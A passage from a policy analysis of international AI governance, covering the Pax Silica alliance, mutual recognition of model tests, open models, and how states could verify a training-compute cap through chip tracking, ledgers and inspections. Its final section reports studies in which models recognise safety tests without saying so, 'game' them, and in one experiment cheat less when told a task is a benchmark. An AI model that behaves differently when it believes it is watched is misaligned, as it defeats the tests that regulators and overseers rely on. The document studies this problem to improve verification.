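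For now, members give up almost nothing by using the agreement. The United States has announced a $250 million fund for the wider initiative, Pax Silica, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or officials had spent. If members later agreed on joint export limits, equipment makers in Japan and South Korea would lose Chinese customers, and China could respond by restricting supplies of the rare earths their factories need.

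The purpose of Pax Silica is security against China, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). It does not aim to set AI safety rules, and in June nearly three dozen countries signed a Pax Silica declaration that favours growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, propose a regime that a few major players could start before drawing in the rest. Pax Silica has brought such a group together, but its purpose partly conflicts with theirs.

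### Shutting out the largest markets

In the older regimes, the penalties worked on countries that needed foreign markets more than those markets needed them, but the leading AI states are in the opposite position. According to the 2023 proposal, private investors put 47 billion dollars into American AI and 13 billion into Chinese AI in 2022, together about 70 per cent of the total for the 15 leading countries.

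A group without the United States could still refuse American models, and the EU has stood up to American industries before, over steel and the Boeing 737 MAX. But Europe could buy steel elsewhere and planes from Airbus, while it has no frontier models that match the best American ones. The United States can also retaliate by restricting chip exports, as Trump threatened in August 2025 to do to countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

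Market access rules may work by changing what companies do, whatever their governments think. Trager and colleagues mention the EU's privacy law, which Apple, Google and Microsoft adopted to keep their European business, and which many other countries then copied. A company that has already paid to test a model thoroughly for the EU gains little by selling an untested version elsewhere.

A developer may, however, release the model elsewhere first. In 2024 Meta withheld a new set of models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the bloc's rules, and released them in other countries. That result is tolerable for a privacy rule, because Europeans' data stay protected. Keeping a model off the EU market protects Europeans much less if the model could help someone on another continent attack a European hospital's computers.

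### Recognising each other's tests

Mutual recognition would make market access rules cheaper to follow, since a developer could pass one government's tests and use the result in every participating country. The obvious starting point is a network of government testing bodies that the United States helped launch in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya.

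Its members have run several joint tests. In the first, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, command of different languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a given text. By mid-2025 they were testing whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. They ran the tests mainly to compare methods, because small differences in how two laboratories run the same test can change the result.

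No member appears to accept another's test results in place of its own. There is little to accept, because these governments do not generally require a company to pass a test before releasing a model. By contrast, when France accepts a Kenyan airworthiness certificate, it gives up a check that it would otherwise make. The EU is the most likely exception. Its officials can test models themselves, before release if necessary (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and could save effort by relying on British results for some risks. The signatories of the Paris Declaration committed themselves to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", which allows such reliance but does not require it.

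Two older systems suggest how recognition might work. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's scheme for electrical products, testing bodies review one another's work, and countries cannot repeat a test that another member has done. In aviation, regulators share findings but each still approves the aircraft. The aviation model suits frontier AI better because a second regulator can catch what the first missed, although none did with the 737 MAX. A mistake in a test would spread much faster with AI than in aviation, because a developer can offer a new model in most of the world on the same day, while an airline takes delivery of its aircraft over several years.

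Secrecy will limit recognition too. A thorough test of whether a model can help people develop biological weapons relies on knowledge that governments do not want to publish, and some tests require access to the model's inner workings. A government would have to accept a foreign result without seeing how the testers reached it. Britain and the United States might do so because they share intelligence. The United States and China seem much less likely to, although a certificate would be most valuable between them.

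### Open models

Trade limits work on goods that officials can stop at a border, but anyone with an internet connection can download an open model. American companies already use Chinese open models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive said the company's customer-service assistant relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, because it was good, fast and cheap.

Suppose the United States were certified, China were not, and Congress had banned Chinese AI as the scheme requires. Airbnb can download Alibaba's Qwen once and run it on American servers, so customs officers would see nothing. The ban would still work on Airbnb, because it is a large public company with lawyers and auditors. But Alibaba would lose little, since it charges nothing for the download, and most of the cost would fall on Airbnb, which would have to pay for a more expensive model. The ban would therefore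 mainly punish the United States, although its purpose is to punish China for breaking the rules.

Trager and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. Under their proposal, data centre operators would have to report customers who use frontier models for high-risk purposes, which would cover anyone renting computing power on a large scale. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and many users could manage on machines too small to need a licence. Alibaba would also lose some income, since it sells access to Qwen through its own cloud service. That loss might matter to a company that gives models away to win cloud customers.

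Only the developer's own government can stop a dangerous open model before it spreads. The example standards would therefore have regulators control the export and copying of a model's weights, and China would have to accept that rule while urging governments to promote open models. Trager and colleagues think a shared interest might help, since none of the five permanent members of the Security Council wants small groups to gain the means to threaten it, and open models could provide those means. That interest has not yet produced a limit on open models. The Paris signatories acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards from open models, but also wanted to preserve the benefits of publishing them.

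### Goods made with AI

In one version of the proposal, certified states would require that any AI used to develop an imported product was trained in a certified state, even if the product itself contains no AI. The Montreal Protocol's members dropped a similar plan for goods such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs because customs officers could not have enforced it.

| What an outsider sells | Montreal Protocol | Equivalent for AI | Can officials check it? |
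|---|---|---|---|
| The controlled thing | CFCs: banned | Paid access to a model | Usually, since the seller is known |
| Goods that contain it | Refrigerators: banned | Software with a model built in | Sometimes, by inspecting the software |
| Goods made with it | Circuit boards: ban dropped | A car part that engineers designed with a model | Hardly ever |

One possible answer is to trace goods from the start. Forestry does this by requiring each company that handles certified wood to hold a certificate, because nobody can tell from a plank how the forest was managed. Trager and colleagues mention this system as a model for goods that look the same whether or not they meet the standard. But a plank physically passes through only a short chain of sawmills and merchants. Tracing AI use in a car would be harder, because a car has thousands of parts and any engineer at any supplier may have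 asked a chatbot for help without keeping a record.

The simpler option is to limit only what officials can check, as the Montreal negotiators did. The ozone treaty succeeded without a ban on circuit boards made with the solvent, partly because its members were phasing out the solvent anyway and few countries stayed outside the treaty. A similar gap would matter more for AI. If a banned model helps a carmaker design better parts at lower cost, the carmaker can sell them in every certified country and take customers from rivals that obey the ban. Those rivals would press their own governments to relax the ban, as European banks do when American banks escape a rule.

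## Verifying frontier AI commitments

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement between states start with chips because governments are more likely to notice the training of a banned model than its use. Training such a model occupies thousands of chips for months, whereas customs officers could hardly ever tell whether an engineer had used it to design a car part.

States would need to check how much computing power a developer used to train a model, where its chips are, which safety tests it ran, and how it uses the model inside the company. For the first two, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the state under suspicion. Some, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means, need almost none. Others depend on the state's permission or on rules about the chips themselves.

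| What to check | What outsiders can learn without consent | What needs access |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The size of a large site and roughly how much electricity it uses | Records of what the chips did, and a way to test those records |
| Where the chips are | Factory output, sales and customs records | Counting chips on site, or signals from the chips |
| Which tests a developer ran | Only what the developer publishes | Running the tests on the right model |
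| How a company uses a model internally | Almost nothing, unless an employee talks | Logs of which model ran on which chips |

Infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large data centre at a distance. Analysts can also roughly calculate a site's computing power from its estimated electricity use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms. If a site draws 140 megawatts, and each chip with its cooling needs 1.4 kilowatts, the site holds about 100,000 chips. But those chips could be simulating the climate, and nobody has published how often analysts using power readings would mistake other work for AI training. Smaller projects are barely detectable this way. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about as much electricity each day as 120 American homes.

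Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford.

For now, governments mostly rely on what developers tell them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check developers' figures for training compute. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, concluded that such self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

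Internal use is the hardest to see, because a company can use a new model for its own research for months before any customer uses it. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, suggests checking that the model a company runs for AI research is a specific one that has passed agreed tests.

### Why chips leave less trace than CFC-11

Scientists traced the illegal CFC-11 because the gas drifted to monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. A data centre releases nothing that would reveal a violation in this way. Its heat shows that a large computer is running, but not whether the computer is training a model that exceeds a limit.

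The physical evidence of training is also becoming harder to detect. A factory had to make a tonne of CFC-11 to sell a tonne, whereas AI developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. Training is also becoming less dependent on a single building. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier. If it can, training will give off about as much heat in total, but no single site will stand out.

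The chip supply chain partly makes up for this. Foam makers could get CFC-11 from any plant with common chemicals and modest equipment, but in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips with features under 14 nanometres, the class that includes advanced AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends concentrating on chips and their suppliers rather than trying to find secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at the factory, or when states first declare them, and then track them. Ansari expects this advantage to fade as more countries learn to make advanced chips, perhaps by 2032 or not until 2036.

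### How the checks would work

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assume that the cheater is a well-funded government. To locate chips, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

A chip could also report its location. Servers in known places would send it a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has hardware that could sign the replies.

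The next task is to show that known chips are not training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a ledger of what its chips did. Inspectors check the ledger and add up the chip-hours they cannot confirm. If those hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

One way of checking a ledger is to repeat parts of the work:

1. While training a model, the developer regularly saves a copy of it and notes which data came next.
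2. The developer gives inspectors a hash of each copy. This is a short code calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file, so inspectors hold a fixed record without seeing the model.
3. Inspectors pick some of the intervals between copies at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training in those intervals and compares the results with the developer's.

If 1 per cent of the entries in a training log are false and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false entry. They can therefore check a very large training run by repeating a small part of it.

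Both governments have to trust the computer in the last step, because it briefly holds the developer's secrets. One scheme in Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* would put simple, single-purpose devices into ordinary data centres and have the states build a shared data centre that each had inspected. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between chips, and computers with no outside connection analyse a random sample of it.

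Inspectors could also limit what chips can do. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Each group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

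The remaining task is to prove that a safety test ran on the right model. Recent Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which seals off part of the chip from its owner. The chip signs a statement of which program it ran, using a secret key built in at the factory. According to Lawfare, a government could then be sure that the correct test ran on the correct data while seeing only the result. The Oxford group notes that this already works on a limited scale for less sensitive calculations. On the H100, confidential computing cannot cover work spread over many chips, so it suits a short test better than a frontier training run.

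### What is ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, combines these tools into six layers. Together, the layers must show that a state has declared its uses truthfully and has no undeclared ones. Each layer could in principle do this by itself, so the others may still work if one fails.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
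|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Log what each chip does | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work adds up to the site's total | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let employees report a breach privately | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
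| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence on all of the above | Hard for other countries to confirm |

The three verification layers that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed this year would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections, informants and spies.

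Ansari's review gives a similar picture for hardware. The estimate in the third row comes from other researchers and covers mechanisms built into chips.

| Stage | Examples | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, power monitoring, customs data, cloud billing records | None |
| Needs engineering | Location signals, a register of chips | No firm estimate |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread |
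| Idea only | Chips that start a large run only if several governments approve | Unknown |

Apart from inspections, the mechanisms a treaty would need most are largely the least developed. If chipmakers began work on built-in counters in January 2027, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and early 2035. Even the earlier date is at the end of the period in which Ansari thinks a few countries will control the supply of advanced chips.

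Other estimates are more hopeful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The device is a secure processor that monitors an AI chip and destroys its own secrets if someone opens the case. Add-on devices avoid the long wait for new chips, which explains much of the difference between the estimates. But in April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had built this device or tested it against a physical attack, so most of that work remains.

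Some of the delay is political, because a device that can measure a chip's work might also be able to switch the chip off, and countries that import American chips would not want the US government to have that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a verification device for enforcement.

Researchers in the two leading AI countries have nevertheless begun to work together on verification. On 24 November 2026, twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how governments can turn broad aims into specific, checkable claims, and distinguishes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the methods described above, inspections and interviews probably count as oversight, signed test results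 as proof, and devices in data centres as infrastructure. The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop the tools in a way both trust, which matters because neither government would rely on a device that the other had built alone.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research, testing and talks with the authorities. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants records that nobody can alter unnoticed and tests that third parties can repeat, but these proposals do not commit either government.

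### A cap on training compute

Suppose that several states, including the United States and China, agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of an H100, and runs at 40 per cent of that rate during training. The time in seconds to reach the cap is the number of operations allowed, divided by the product of the number of chips and 4 × 10¹⁴. The last column gives the results for a cap ten times as high.

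| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 weeks | 19 months |
| 20,000 | 2 weeks | Nearly 5 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks |

With the lower cap, an inspector who visits a large site every month could discover a breach only after the training had finished. A higher cap gives inspectors more time but also permits more capable models.

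Inspectors would use the ledger as evidence at a declared site. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors cannot be sure that the chips ran at only 40 per cent of their maximum speed, so they have to assume full speed, at which 10²⁵ operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours. They can therefore clear the site for that month only if they confirm more than 80 per cent of its chip-hours.

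Unconfirmed hours also add up over months. If 5 per cent stay unconfirmed, that is 720,000 chip-hours a month, enough for a forbidden run in just under four months. If inspectors could prove that the chips never exceeded 40 per cent of full speed, the same unconfirmed hours would take almost ten months to reach the cap. This is why Baker and colleagues include a better estimate of how fast a cluster can really work in their list of research problems.

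An undeclared site has no ledger to inspect, so the evidence would be indirect: chips that left a factory but appear on no register, an unexplained heat source, or an employee who comes forward. Any of these would justify demanding an inspection, and a refusal would look suspicious.

Under the earlier calculation for fast progress, the others can take at most 18 months to respond if the cheat's lead disappears once they do, and just under six months if the lead lasts.

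Suppose inspectors check declared sites every month and the states then need two months to settle what happened. The states could respond within three months, which meets both limits. If the other states also had to give four months' notice before leaving the agreement and resuming training, the total would be seven months, which is too long if the lead lasts.

Undeclared sites are harder to check. If officials compare the chip register with sales once a year and need three months to follow up a gap, a breach could last 15 months, which is within the longer limit but far beyond the shorter one. If American companies had stopped with the seven-month lead that Finke estimates, Chinese companies that secretly carried on would by then be eight months ahead. If the breach lasted only three months, they would still be four months behind.

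The cap would also weaken with time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained at the cap in three years would match one trained today with eight times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would reopen the bargaining between the leader and the follower. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, either by fine-tuning it, a short round of extra training that usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing power, or by using more computation for each answer.

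Baker and colleagues make the related point that even if inspectors prove a model took fewer operations than the limit, someone still has to show that models under the limit are safe.

### Models that recognise a test

Governments would therefore also want certificates based on tests of the models themselves. Confidential computing can prove which model took a test, but not that the model will behave the same way afterwards, and many models now recognise when someone is testing them. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 2 December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

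Models often recognise tests without saying so. In the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The previous model identified 72 per cent and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. The problem would therefore affect certificates from both the United States and China.

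Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work, where the models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the explanation was right or wrong.

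*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in November that seems to contradict this finding. When given a task that tempted it to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post calls these results very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line also said that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", which was a strong hint about the purpose of the test.

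Errors in either direction matter for a certificate. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a government may admit a dangerous model based on an honest report. If it behaves worse in tests, as in OpenAI's comparison, the government may shut out a safe model and be accused of protectionism, as Canada's regulator was over the Gulfstream jets. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that the problem becomes harder to detect as models become more capable, because they will probably be better at concealing their awareness of being tested.

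One remedy is to compare test results with records of what the model does in ordinary work, as OpenAI did with its own models. A foreign inspector would also need those records, which contain customers' data and the company's research. Sealed computers could analyse them and release only a summary, but a state would still be giving its rival's inspectors an indirect view of its companies' daily work, which few governments have allowed for any technology.
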